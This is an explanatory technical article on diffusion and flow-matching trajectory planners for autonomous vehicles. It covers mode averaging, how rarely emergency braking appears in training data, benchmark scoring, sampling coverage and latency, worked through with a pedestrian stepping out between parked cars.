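# Diffusion planners for self-driving cars: sampling alternative trajectories, rare hazards and severe failures

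## What is a diffusion planner, and why are rare events hard for it?

A diffusion planner is a model that plans a self-driving car's path over the next few seconds by turning random noise into a path, step by step. Because the noise differs each time, the same street scene can yield several different plans. The technique comes from image generators, and robotics researchers applied it to movement before it spread to driving. It is appealing for safety because a car that can plan both to brake and to steer around an obstacle has more options than a car with a single plan. It is less clear whether the extra options help in an emergency, partly because the recordings used to train these models contain very few emergencies.

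### From the scene to the steering wheel

A self-driving car first builds a picture of its surroundings, including the lanes, the traffic lights, and the other road users and their recent movements. The planner uses this scene and the route to produce a trajectory, a path with times attached, which usually covers the next 4 to 8 seconds. A controller then works out the steering and the acceleration or braking needed to follow it. The cycle repeats a moment later with an updated scene. Diffusion Planner, presented in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), generates positions and headings at ten points per second for eight seconds, and can produce a new trajectory about twenty times a second. End-to-end planners instead start from camera images.

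Suppose the car the planner drives (the ego vehicle) is travelling at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, along a row of parked cars. A pedestrian steps out between two of them, 20 metres ahead. The ego vehicle can brake, steer around the pedestrian, or carry on and rely on the pedestrian stepping back.

A very similar event happened in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. The case illustrates this kind of event but is not evidence about diffusion planners.

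Most learned planners are trained by imitation. Engineers record human driving, cut it into short scenes, and train a network to reproduce what the driver did next. For each scene the network proposes a trajectory, a formula measures its distance from the recorded one, and training adjusts the network to reduce that distance. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the public dataset nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Engineers don't have to write a rule for pedestrians between parked cars, but each scene gives the network only one answer to learn from, which is what that driver did that day.

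### Why the average of two good plans can be a bad one

The recordings might hold many scenes like the one with the pedestrian, in which half the drivers braked and half steered around. Both plans avoid a collision. A driver who brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops after two seconds and 10 metres, well short of the pedestrian. A driver who steers keeps the same speed, moves 2 metres to the side and passes the pedestrian after two seconds.

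A network that must give a single answer, and is penalised by the squared distance to whatever the driver did, does best by predicting the average. Three seconds in, the braking car stands at 10 metres, while the steering car is 30 metres down the road and 2 metres to the side. The average is 20 metres down the road and 1 metre to the side. A car is nearly 2 metres wide, so its front corner hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h, which no driver in the data did. This fault is usually called the mode-averaging problem, for instance in *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025), and a situation with several distinct reasonable outcomes is called multimodal.

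Averaging is sometimes harmless. If two drivers both brake, one slightly later than the other, the average of their plans is still a sensible stop. If 95 drivers in 100 brake, the average is nearly a braking plan. Averaging causes problems when the options are far apart and each makes up a substantial share of the data.

A diffusion model avoids a plan halfway between braking and steering because it generates one trajectory at a time instead of summarising the options. Training adds random noise, from a little to a lot, to recorded trajectories and teaches the network to recover the originals, given the scene. To make a plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of several denoising steps, until a smooth trajectory is left. A partly denoised trajectory between braking and steering resembles nothing in the recordings, so later steps move it towards one or the other,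 depending largely on the starting noise. Each finished trajectory is called a sample, and drawing another may give a different result.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed the effect in *Diffusion Policy*, which brought the method to robot control. Their robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go round it on the left or right. Each run of the diffusion model committed to one side, while two older methods favoured one side and a third failed to settle on either. In driving, Zheng and colleagues drew several samples at one intersection without giving the model a route, and got clearly distinct trajectories for turning left, turning right and going straight.

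*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, compares a network trained to give a single trajectory with the same network trained as a diffusion model. On 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, the rate of failures from wrong acceleration or braking fell from 0.505 to 0.391 with diffusion. The share of routes completed successfully rose from 51.7 to 56.2 percent, but this gain is uncertain because the diffusion result had a spread of 4.7 points. A single-answer network that gave the path and the speed separately, which removes much of the ambiguity from its training, reached 57.4 percent without the extra computation of sampling. Combining diffusion with separate path and speed outputs raised the share to 59.4 percent.

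### Why recorded driving teaches little about emergencies

A rare event is a situation that occurs so seldom that the training data contain few or no examples of it. Such situations are together called the long tail. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard braking, defined as slowing at more than 3 metres per second squared, made up about 1.5 percent of the frames in a large set of driving recordings. Even a firm stop at a traffic light can exceed that threshold, and an emergency stop on a dry road is more than twice as hard.

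Waymo's figures for unusual situations are lower still. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of the company's driving logs for difficult cases such as pedestrian encounters, cut-ins and debris on the road. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03 percent of the total.

Imitation learning minimises the error averaged over all frames, so a behaviour that fills 1.5 percent of the frames contributes roughly 1.5 percent of the training error, or somewhat more because networks make larger errors there. In the baseline model of Sudhakar and colleagues, the average error near traffic lights was 0.98 metres where the driver was about to slow down, against 0.73 metres overall. This difference is far too small to reflect how much more serious some errors are, since missing a stop for a pedestrian can kill, while cruising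 30 centimetres off the recorded line is harmless.

The rest of the data is mostly easy. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, tests a "planner" that sees nothing and holds its current speed and heading. On unfiltered driving, this planner scored 79 percent and human drivers scored 91. After the researchers removed the trivial scenes, the planner scored 22 percent and the humans 95. A network can therefore imitate ordinary driving well while having learned almost nothing about emergencies.

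In the example, nearly all the recorded scenes with a row of parked cars end with nobody stepping out and the driver carrying on. A diffusion model trained on them learns to reproduce the recorded behaviours, including rare ones, in roughly the proportions it was shown. If the recordings contain no emergency stop, drawing more samples will not produce one. Sudhakar and colleagues concede that their own method also cannot produce a behaviour that is missing from the logs.

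The related-work survey in *MOJITO* (2026) cites Diffusion-ES, a method that reached actions that were not in its training data. It did this by searching among sampled trajectories with an outside reward, not through imitation alone. How well a planner handles rare events therefore depends heavily on what its designers add to the recordings, such as a reward, a safety rule, or artificial scenes.

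### Three uses for samples

Researchers draw samples for different purposes, and a result for one purpose says little about the others.

The first is to find the ego vehicle's own plan. The model proposes several trajectories for the scene with the pedestrian, such as two stops and a swerve, and a scorer ranks them and picks the one to drive. Some systems skip the ranking and drive a single sample.

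Samples can also represent what other road users may do. The pedestrian might keep walking, freeze or turn back, and an oncoming car might or might not leave room for a swerve. *MOJITO* describes MotionDiffuser as an early model of this kind. MotionDiffuser learned the joint movements of several road users, so each sample is a consistent future for all of them. Diffusion Planner combines this prediction with planning by generating the trajectories of the ego vehicle and its neighbours in the same sample.

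In the third use, a generative model creates hazards offline for testing or training. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a method that steers a diffusion model towards dangerous scenes, but warns that this may produce only a narrow set of cases. *OnCue* (2026), which is close to the running example, generates hazards in which something blocks the view, controls their timing, and adds them to recorded driving for training.

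### How planners are tested and scored

An open-loop test measures how far a planner's proposed trajectory is from what the human driver did in a recording, and the plan doesn't change what happens next in that recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated or real car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. If it brakes a little late, it has to plan its next move when it is already too close to what is ahead.

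Open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ widely. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested UrbanDriver, an imitation-trained planner that does not use diffusion, and it scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop but 0.68 in closed loop. A simple rule-based planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop. In scenes where the ego vehicle had to wait for a pedestrian to cross, UrbanDriver fell from 0.81 in open loop to 0.22 in closed loop, where none of the four planners tested scored above 0.30. Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the drop to small deviations that lead a car into situations its training data never contained. Similarly, Holtz and colleagues found that a change to the input of one of their planners raised its success rate from 36 to 57 percent, while its average open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

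Papers on diffusion planners often report two scores. The nuPlan closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 (0 to 1 in some papers), and each simulated drive lasts 15 seconds. The NAVSIM score, or PDMS, comes from a test that is partway between open-loop and closed-loop. The planner proposes one trajectory, the simulated car follows it for four seconds, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, this measures one trajectory against a fixed future, not longer driving among road users who react.

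| | nuPlan closed-loop score | NAVSIM score (PDMS, version 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
| The planner answers | ten times a second | once |
| Other road users | replay the recording; in "reactive" mode vehicles respond, pedestrians and cyclists do not | replay the recording |
| Can cut the score to zero | at-fault collision, leaving the drivable area, driving into oncoming traffic, too little progress | at-fault collision, leaving the drivable area |
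| Weighted average of the rest | time to collision 5, progress 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 | time to collision 5, progress 5, comfort 2 |

An at-fault collision is one that the test's rules attribute to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, this includes hitting something ahead, something stationary, or a vehicle in the next lane during a lane change. It excludes being hit from behind by another car and being hit by anything while standing still. NAVSIM's rules are similar. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes them as counting a sideways collision only if the ego vehicle straddles lanes or has left the drivable area. The planner therefore scores zero if its front bumper strikes a pedestrian, but gets no collision penalty if a pedestrian runs into the door while the car is keeping to its lane. One collision with a traffic cone or similar object halves the score.

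Time to collision is how long the ego vehicle and another road user would take to collide if both kept their speed and heading. nuPlan scores it as pass or fail, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives the limit as 0.95 seconds. The paper also reports that a planner's whole score is zero if it covers less than 20 percent of the human driver's distance.

In the pedestrian example, a planner that makes an emergency stop just in time loses the points for time to collision and comfort. Even with full points for progress and speed, it scores 9 of 16, or 56 out of 100. A planner that swerves onto an empty pavement and harms nobody gets zero, the same as one that runs the pedestrian over. Xu and colleagues criticise PDMS for this, arguing that partly leaving the road can be reasonable in an emergency and that comfort should come second.

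### Collisions and severe failures

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. On NAVSIM, the planner of Holtz and colleagues scored 86.6 against 83.4 for UniAD, an older planner, but its collision subscore was only slightly higher, at 98.1 against 97.8. Most of the gain came from staying within the drivable area and making faster progress.

Fewer collisions also don't necessarily mean fewer severe failures, meaning crashes likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Neither benchmark measures how hard the impact was. In Santa Monica, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the child, according to Waymo's account in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Braking had therefore removed at least seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy. Either simulation would score that collision zero, the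 same as hitting the child at the full 17 mph.

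## How does a diffusion planner generate several trajectories, and does the variety matter?

Whether a diffusion planner produces different plans from different starting noise depends on details of its training and sampling. Diffusion Planner, by Zheng and colleagues, is a good example to follow step by step because its designers published nearly all of its settings.

### From noise to an eight-second plan

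Diffusion Planner works from a description of the scene supplied by other software in the car. This description covers the positions, speeds, sizes and types of up to 32 neighbouring vehicles over the past two seconds, the stationary objects, the lanes within 100 metres with their traffic lights and speed limits, and the lanes that make up the route. For the ego vehicle, it includes only the current position and heading. Zheng and colleagues leave out the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration because a network that has them can learn shortcuts, such as continuing whatever the car is already doing. When they put these inputs back, the score on one nuPlan test set fell from 89 to 79.

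The planner outputs 3,520 numbers, written x₀ below, that describe the future motion of the ego vehicle and its ten nearest neighbours. Each of the eleven vehicles has 80 points, one for every tenth of a second over eight seconds, and each point consists of two coordinates plus the sine and cosine of the heading. Because one sample covers all eleven vehicles, the ego vehicle's plan and the predictions for its neighbours can fit together. For example, if the ego vehicle merges, the car behind it in the same sample can slow down to make room.

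Training takes a recorded x₀ and adds noise to it. A noise time t runs from 0 (the recording) to 1 (practically pure noise):

xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε

Here ε is a block of random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise level σₜ grows with t, and αₜ = √(1 − σₜ²) shrinks to match, so the overall scale stays about the same. The network receives the noisy xₜ, the time t and the scene C, and outputs an estimate μ of the clean trajectories. Training adjusts the network to minimise

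loss = average of ‖μ(xₜ, t, C) − x₀‖²

over scenes, noise times and random draws.

This is a squared error again, the same penalty that drives a single-answer network to the average of braking and steering. A diffusion model also averages the two, but only while the trajectory is mostly noise. As the noise falls, its estimate moves towards one plan. In the pedestrian example, suppose the car travels 10 metres in three seconds under the braking plan and 30 metres under the steering plan, and each plan makes up half of the data. Suppose also that the noisy value of this distance lies 2 metres to the steering side of the midpoint. Under Diffusion Planner's noise schedule, the noise at t = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 19 metres, so those 2 metres carry almost no information, and the estimate with the smallest expected error is 20.2 metres, nearly the plain average. At t = 0.1 the noise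 is down to about 6 metres and the best estimate is 24.3 metres. At t = 0.05 it is 29.3 metres, close to the steering plan. When the model uses all the points of a trajectory, the estimate moves towards one plan earlier in denoising, because each point adds evidence.

To generate a plan, the sampler needs a direction to move in at every noise level. It gets this from the score, which is the gradient of the log-density: the direction in which a noisy trajectory becomes more probable fastest, given the scene. If x₀ were known, xₜ would follow a bell curve around αₜ · x₀, and the slope of the log-density would be (αₜ · x₀ − xₜ) / σₜ². While the car is driving, x₀ is unknown, so the slope has to average over every x₀ that could lie behind xₜ. A network trained on squared error estimates exactly that average, which gives

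score(xₜ) ≈ (αₜ · μ(xₜ, t, C) − xₜ) / σₜ²

The score goes into a differential equation that leads from t = 1 back to t = 0:

dxₜ/dt = f(t) · xₜ − ½ · g(t)² · score(xₜ)

The noise schedule fixes f and g. The equation has no random term, so for a given scene, the starting noise alone determines the plan. A solver approximates the equation in a limited number of denoising steps. In the simplest kind of step, the solver takes the network's current estimate of the clean trajectories, calculates the noise this implies, and mixes the two again with less noise. Diffusion Planner uses a more accurate solver, DPM-Solver++, with ten steps, which is fast enough to produce 20 plans a second on a single A6000 graphics card.

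The planner's score also depends on a training step unrelated to sampling. Zheng and colleagues nudge the ego vehicle off its recorded state and replace the first two seconds of the recorded trajectory with a smooth path that rejoins it, so that the network learns to recover from small errors. Without this step, the score fell from 89 to 77.

### Starting from preset trajectories

Ten or twenty steps are harder to fit into the time available to an end-to-end planner. In *DiffusionDrive*, Liao, Chen and colleagues took Transfuser, an older planner that turns camera and laser-scanner data into one trajectory, and replaced its output layer with a standard diffusion model of 20 denoising steps. Planning time rose from 0.2 to 130 milliseconds, and the whole system slowed from 60 to 7 frames per second.

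The variety they had hoped for was also missing. Liao and colleagues drew 20 samples per scene and found them lying almost on top of one another. This is mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only one or a few of the distinct behaviours in its training data. To measure it, they compared the area that each trajectory covers with the area that all of them cover together:

D = 1 − average of (area of one trajectory / area of all trajectories together)

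On a measure of diversity based on overlap, twenty identical trajectories score 0 and twenty of equal size that never overlap score 95 percent. The standard diffusion model scored 11 percent. *FlowR2A* attributes this low score to training on only one recorded trajectory per scene, which teaches the model a single answer for that scene, whatever the noise.

DiffusionDrive therefore starts from 20 preset trajectories, called anchors, which a clustering algorithm extracts from the training data. It adds a little noise to each, in the same way as before but with the anchor in place of the recording:

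xₜ = αₜ · anchor + σₜ · ε

The noise stops at step 50 of a 1,000-step schedule, so each noisy anchor still resembles the original. In training, the network learns to turn the anchor closest to the human driver's trajectory into that trajectory and give it a high confidence score, while giving the other 19 anchors low scores. In use, the network denoises 20 noisy anchors in two steps, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score. The diversity score D rose to 74 percent, and the system ran at 45 frames per second.

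The anchors spread out the starting points, but training does little to constrain where 19 of them end up. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, concede in the follow-up paper *DiffusionDriveV2* that imitation alone forces DiffusionDrive to trade diversity against consistently good trajectories, and they add reinforcement learning to constrain the other 19. *FlowR2A* objects that whenever an anchor is the closest one, it learns only that scene's single recorded trajectory, so the samples around each anchor can still collapse. If that is right, most of DiffusionDrive's variety comes from choosing among 20 presets.

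### Flow matching

Many newer planners use flow matching, which also travels from noise to data but along a simpler path. It joins a block of noise a₀ and a recorded action sequence a₁ by a straight line, with s running from 0 to 1:

a(s) = (1 − s) · a₀ + s · a₁

The velocity along this line is a₁ − a₀ everywhere. A network v learns to predict it from a point on the line:

loss = average of ‖v(a(s), s, C) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

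To generate a plan, the sampler draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in K small moves, known as Euler steps:

a ← a + (1/K) · v(a, s, C)

Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy*, a robotics study, that this squared error also leads to averaging. Lines that connect different starts to different recorded actions cross, and at a crossing the network can only predict their mean velocity. As in diffusion, the outcomes differ because the random starts differ.

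*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the two methods as views of the same velocity field, which changes over time and carries noise to data. Given the noisy trajectory, simple algebra converts an estimate of the clean trajectory, the noise or the velocity into either of the others. In practice the methods differ mostly in the number of steps. *MeanFuser* (2026) needs only one step, and using it to replace the single-answer output layer of a Transfuser baseline raised the NAVSIM score by 3.3 points.

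### From several samples to one plan

A car can drive only one trajectory, and the simplest way to choose it is to draw a single sample, as Diffusion Planner does on its own. In a second version, Zheng and colleagues add a refinement module from an earlier planner. The module shifts the sampled trajectory by various offsets, scores the results with hand-written rules and selects the highest-scoring one. Much of the variety in this version comes from the offsets, while the diffusion model supplies a good starting trajectory.

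DiffusionDrive's scorer is trained to identify the anchor nearest to what the human driver did, so a high score means that a human would probably have done something similar. The score contains no direct information about collisions.

*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates steering, throttle and brake commands for the next instant instead of a trajectory. The model draws several candidates and executes the one closest, on average, to the others. On Bench2Drive, the set of 220 short CARLA routes that Holtz and colleagues also used, a single-answer version had a driving score of 67.5, one diffusion draw scored 70.1, and the draw closest to the others scored 77.9.

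Most of that gain came from choosing the most central sample, which discards unusual ones. This is a sensible way to filter out an occasional bad sample, but it works poorly in the pedestrian example. If nine samples carry on and one brakes, the chosen sample will be one that carries on.

### What each step costs

Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA, writes a short explanation of its planned action and then generates a trajectory by diffusion. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long each part of this process takes on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. By default the model generates one trajectory, which took about 4 seconds. Diffusion starts with a random sequence of 64 accelerations and curvatures, covering 6.4 seconds of driving, and refines it in ten steps. Each step adds the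 network's output multiplied by 0.1, which is the Euler scheme above with K = 10.

Each diffusion step took 63 milliseconds, and all ten took about 0.65 seconds, roughly a sixth of the total time. Processing images and text took the rest. The explanation alone is 11 to 20 word fragments long, generated at about ten per second, so it takes one to two seconds.

| Planner | Computer | Denoising steps | Time per step | All steps |
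|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser with standard diffusion | NVIDIA 4090 | 20 | 6.5 ms | 130 ms |
| DiffusionDrive | NVIDIA 4090 | 2 | 3.8 ms | 7.6 ms |
| Diffusion Planner | A6000 | 10 | 5 ms or less | 50 ms or less |
| Alpamayo 1, original code | DGX Spark | 10 | 63 ms | 650 ms |
| Alpamayo 1, optimised code | DGX Spark | 10 | 47 ms | 470 ms |

At 36 km/h, the ego vehicle covers 40 metres in four seconds, twice the distance to the pedestrian. It covers half a metre in the 50 milliseconds that Diffusion Planner needs. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that four seconds is too slow for real-time driving, and note that developers often run such models alongside a lighter planner.

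Generating more trajectories takes longer. Alpamayo 1 took 13.3 seconds to generate six, because it writes a separate explanation for each. Jeon and colleagues changed the code so that all six share one explanation and sped up the denoising, cutting the time to 4.1 seconds. Quality hardly changed. The average error of the best of six trajectories went from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and the distance driven in simulation before the first failure went from 132 to 137 metres. The trajectories also looked about as varied as before, though this is based on comparing pictures of scenes. The random start seems to provide about as much variety as six separate explanations did.

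### Do the gains come from variety?

Zheng and colleagues reduce the variety with low-temperature sampling, which shrinks the random part of the process. In a sampler whose only randomness is the starting noise, this amounts to starting from weaker noise. They set the temperature to 0.5 when the car follows Diffusion Planner's sample directly and 0.1 when the refinement module is added, where 1 would be full strength. They report that a low temperature makes the trajectories more stable. But their appendix adds that, without refinement, a higher temperature helped to produce good trajectories, while the refinement module evaluates trajectories better when its input is steady. So some randomness seems to be useful, but less than the model learned from the data.

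Lowering the temperature makes uncommon plans even rarer. Suppose that 95 percent of drivers in some scene brake, 5 percent steer, and the model has learned these shares perfectly. Along the direction that separates the two plans, starting noise more than 1.645 standard deviations to one side leads to steering. At a temperature of 0.5, only a draw beyond 3.29 standard deviations leads to steering, which happens once in 2,000 draws instead of once in 20. At 0.1 it practically never happens. A plan that half the drivers choose keeps its half share. The real planner works in thousands of dimensions and the boundary between its plans is unlikely to be this simple, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

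#### Evidence from robots

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) investigated why generative models do so well in robot control. On 28 benchmarks in which a robot learns from demonstrations, they compared flow matching, with nine Euler steps, against networks that give a single answer. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative model a more modern network, but Pan and colleagues used the same architectures for both. Flow matching won by more than 5 percent on only a handful of tasks, which demanded high precision. The gap was small on tasks known for having several valid solutions, such as pushing a T-shaped block.

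They also looked for distinct plans directly by drawing many samples in situations where left and right were equally good, and found one cluster of actions instead of two. They then had the robot execute the average of 64 samples, which should fail badly if the samples contain different plans. The success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on the block task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on hanging up a tool.

Finally, they used a trained policy, with its noise fixed at zero, to produce new demonstrations in which each situation has exactly one answer. Flow matching still beat the single-answer network by 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 on the original human demonstrations. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, which is more than the "somewhat" Pan and colleagues describe. Variety in the human data may therefore explain a fair part of the advantage on those tasks, though it can't explain all of it.

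Their own explanation is iterative computation: the network makes a first attempt and then corrects it, and training supervises both stages. To test this they built a policy with only two steps and no randomness in use. With o for the observation, a for the demonstrated action and z for noise, its training loss is

loss = average of ‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9 · a + 0.1 · z, 0.9) − a‖²

The first term trains the network to guess the action from scratch, and the second trains it to correct a copy of the true action with a little noise mixed in. This policy cannot represent two plans for the same observation, yet it matched flow matching almost everywhere. On LIBERO-10, a set of robot manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 82.2 percent of attempts, compared with 81.6 percent for flow matching and 78.0 percent for the single-answer network. The advantage over a single-answer network disappeared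 when the policy had only the training noise or only the second step. Pan and colleagues think the combination keeps actions plausible when the robot drifts into situations outside its training data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested whether a diffusion model learns two plans when the data clearly contain both. They placed the T-shaped block half a turn from its target, so that pushing it clockwise and anticlockwise were equally good, and paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. Each of the ten training runs produced a policy that pushed mostly in one direction, on average in 97.6 percent of attempts. Eight policies never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The main direction differed from run to run.

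The diffusion method itself can produce both directions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained network with the ideal estimate, calculated directly from the demonstrations, the same sampler produced the two directions about equally often. The trained networks had failed to learn the tipping described above, where the best estimate swings from the average to one plan. At the noise level where the two plans begin to separate, the network's response to a shift from one plan towards the other was only 5.6 percent of the ideal response. Ordinary training pairs each action with random noise, so nearly identical noisy inputs have contradictory targets, which makes the swing hard to learn.

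The remedy is to match actions and noise within each batch so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Each plan then gets its own region of the noise. With this change, the policy chose the neglected direction in 35 percent of attempts, up from 2.4 percent, and performed as well on the block as before. Results on other tasks got worse. Success at rotating an object with a QR code fell from 86.7 to 73.3 percent, largely because the recovered plan worked only 40 percent of the time. In two tests on a real humanoid robot, success fell from 75 to 60 percent and from 100 to 90 percent, though with a single training run each. A driving planner that recovered a swerve with a 40 percent success rate would therefore also need a good scorer.

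#### What carries over to driving

These experiments used between tens and a few hundred demonstrations per task, whereas Zheng and colleagues trained on a million driving scenes. Some of the findings probably still carry over to driving. Pan and colleagues suspect that their robots showed no distinct plans because the observations are so detailed that two nearly identical ones rarely occur with conflicting actions. The same is true of street scenes, each of which has only one recorded trajectory. The 11 percent diversity that Liao and colleagues measured looks like the same collapse that Zhang and colleagues found in the block task.

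Liao and colleagues report the NAVSIM score and the diversity at each step from Transfuser to DiffusionDrive. Standard diffusion added 0.6 points, with 11 percent diversity. The anchors added another 1.1 points and raised diversity to 70 percent. The largest gain, 2.4 points, came from a better network for relating the trajectories to the scene, which raised diversity only to 74 percent. Repeated denoising doesn't explain much either, since DiffusionDrive scores 87.9 with one denoising step and 88.1 with two. Holtz and colleagues found that separate outputs for path and speed did about as well as diffusion, which also suggests that a planner can get much of the benefit without sampling.

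Jia and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to use randomness only where the demonstrations call for it. Their policy starts flow matching from a mixture,

a₀ = (1 − w) · recent motion + w · noise

with a learned weight w between 0 and 1, and takes fewer steps where w is small. On real robots it needed about 5 milliseconds per decision, against 28 for ordinary flow matching, and it succeeded more often. The target for w comes from how widely the next actions differ among training examples with similar recent motion. For driving this could backfire. The recent motion before a pedestrian steps out is ordinary cruising, and nearly every recorded continuation is more cruising, so a weight trained this way would probably be low just when a different plan is needed.

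### The case for variety

The clearest demonstration of variety in driving is still a test by Zheng and colleagues at a three-way intersection, where their planner produced a distinct trajectory for each exit. They had switched off low-temperature sampling for this test, and once they added the route, the model turned left as instructed. The test shows that a diffusion planner can represent three distinct behaviours, which Pan and colleagues rarely saw in robots. But those behaviours led to three different destinations, and a real car is given its destination. The test did not examine the choices that matter in an emergency, such as braking or steering around a hazard, which remain open after the route is fixed.

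Single-answer models fail where the data contain two good plans of similar weight. In one of Jia and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent can cross an intersection safely by either slowing down or speeding up. Across their tasks of this kind, a policy without random starts sometimes learned fastest but often failed completely, because it averaged the options. Pan and colleagues agree that with truly multimodal data, generative models learn both plans while single-answer networks produce a plan between them, and dispute only how often such data occur.

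More candidates can also help by covering more possibilities. DiffusionDrive scored 84.9 on NAVSIM with 10 samples, 88.1 with 20 and 88.2 with 40, so the benefit ended at around 20 samples, which is about the number of anchors. *MeanFuser* used fewer proposals than DiffusionDrive but still had fewer scenes in which every proposal missed the human's trajectory or left the road. The number of candidates is thus a poor measure of variety. *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (2026) argues that this holds across the field, because a planner with many candidates may still produce near-duplicates.

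The best argument for variety is that a planner needs an alternative when its preferred plan stops working. Zhang and colleagues note that a policy that has collapsed to one plan can fail when an obstacle blocks it, even though the training data contained a way around, and they name driving as a field where such rare situations matter. The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this benefit. NAVSIM only replays the recorded movements of other road users, so the human driver's trajectory is almost always still free, and a planner that knows only the most common response to each scene loses little. A second plan helps in scenes where the common response leads to a crash, and those scenes are rare in both the tests and the training data.

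## Do the samples include an emergency stop when a pedestrian steps out?

When a pedestrian steps out, at least one sampled trajectory has to stop or swerve in time, and the scorer has to pick it. The chance that the samples include such a trajectory depends on how often a single draw produces one.

### How many draws it takes

Suppose each draw in a given scene has the same probability p of being a safe manoeuvre, independently of the others. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and K draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one of them is safe is

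coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Coverage reaches 95 percent once K exceeds ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which for small p is about 3/p.

| Chance of a safe plan per draw | Coverage with 6 draws | Coverage with 32 draws | Draws for 95 percent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 47 percent | 97 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 6 percent | 28 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 3 percent | 2,995 |

Hard braking makes up about 1.5 percent of the frames in the recordings Sudhakar and colleagues studied. Much of it is presumably a response to ordinary traffic rather than to pedestrians stepping out, so the lower rows are probably closer to a real emergency. Low-temperature sampling, which weakens the starting noise, would lower p further.

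The formula also overstates coverage when p differs between scenes. If a planner always brakes in 10 of 1,000 scenes and never brakes in the other 990, its average p is 1 percent, and the formula gives 28 percent coverage with 32 draws. The true coverage is 1 percent, even with 3,000 draws. For a given average p, coverage is highest when every scene has the same p, and in real planners p varies between scenes to some degree.

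Even when the samples include a safe plan, the scorer may reject it. If the scorer picks a safe plan in a fraction r of the cases where one exists, the chance that the car drives a safe plan is r times the coverage. With a rule that picks the most central sample, like that of Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, r is close to zero when only one plan in 32 brakes.

### How much time the car has

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, roughly the limit for a passenger car on a dry road, it stops in 12.1 metres. If a pedestrian steps out one second ahead, 13.9 metres away, the car has only 1.8 metres, or 0.13 seconds, in which to detect the pedestrian, plan the stop and build up braking force.

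More generally, if the car would reach the pedestrian in τ seconds at its current speed v, and brakes at a, the time available for all delays is

delay budget = τ − v / (2a)

If a pedestrian steps out one second ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h, the car must start braking within 0.38 seconds to stop in time. Above 58 km/h, no planner can stop the car in time, even by braking immediately. Moving 2 metres sideways within the second needs a lateral acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which tyres can supply, but the space beside the car has to be free.

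Planning alone can take up much of the 0.13 seconds. In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) measured 101 milliseconds for Diffusion Planner from input to finished trajectory, about three quarters of that time. Their faster version took 18 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time taken by the cameras and the software that locates the pedestrian.

Braking late still reduces the impact speed. In the example at 50 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h if the total delay is a quarter of a second, and at 33 km/h if it is half a second.

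Simulated step-outs show the same limit. *CoSel* (2026) describes a planner that combines the car's sensors with a roadside sensor unit, and tests it in 40 scenarios where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction. The car hit the pedestrian in 11. Nine of those collisions came from the 18 scenarios where the pedestrian entered the lane about one second after becoming visible, too late for the car to stop fully. A fair test of a planner has to separate such cases from those where the car could have stopped.

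### Pedestrians inserted into real driving scenes

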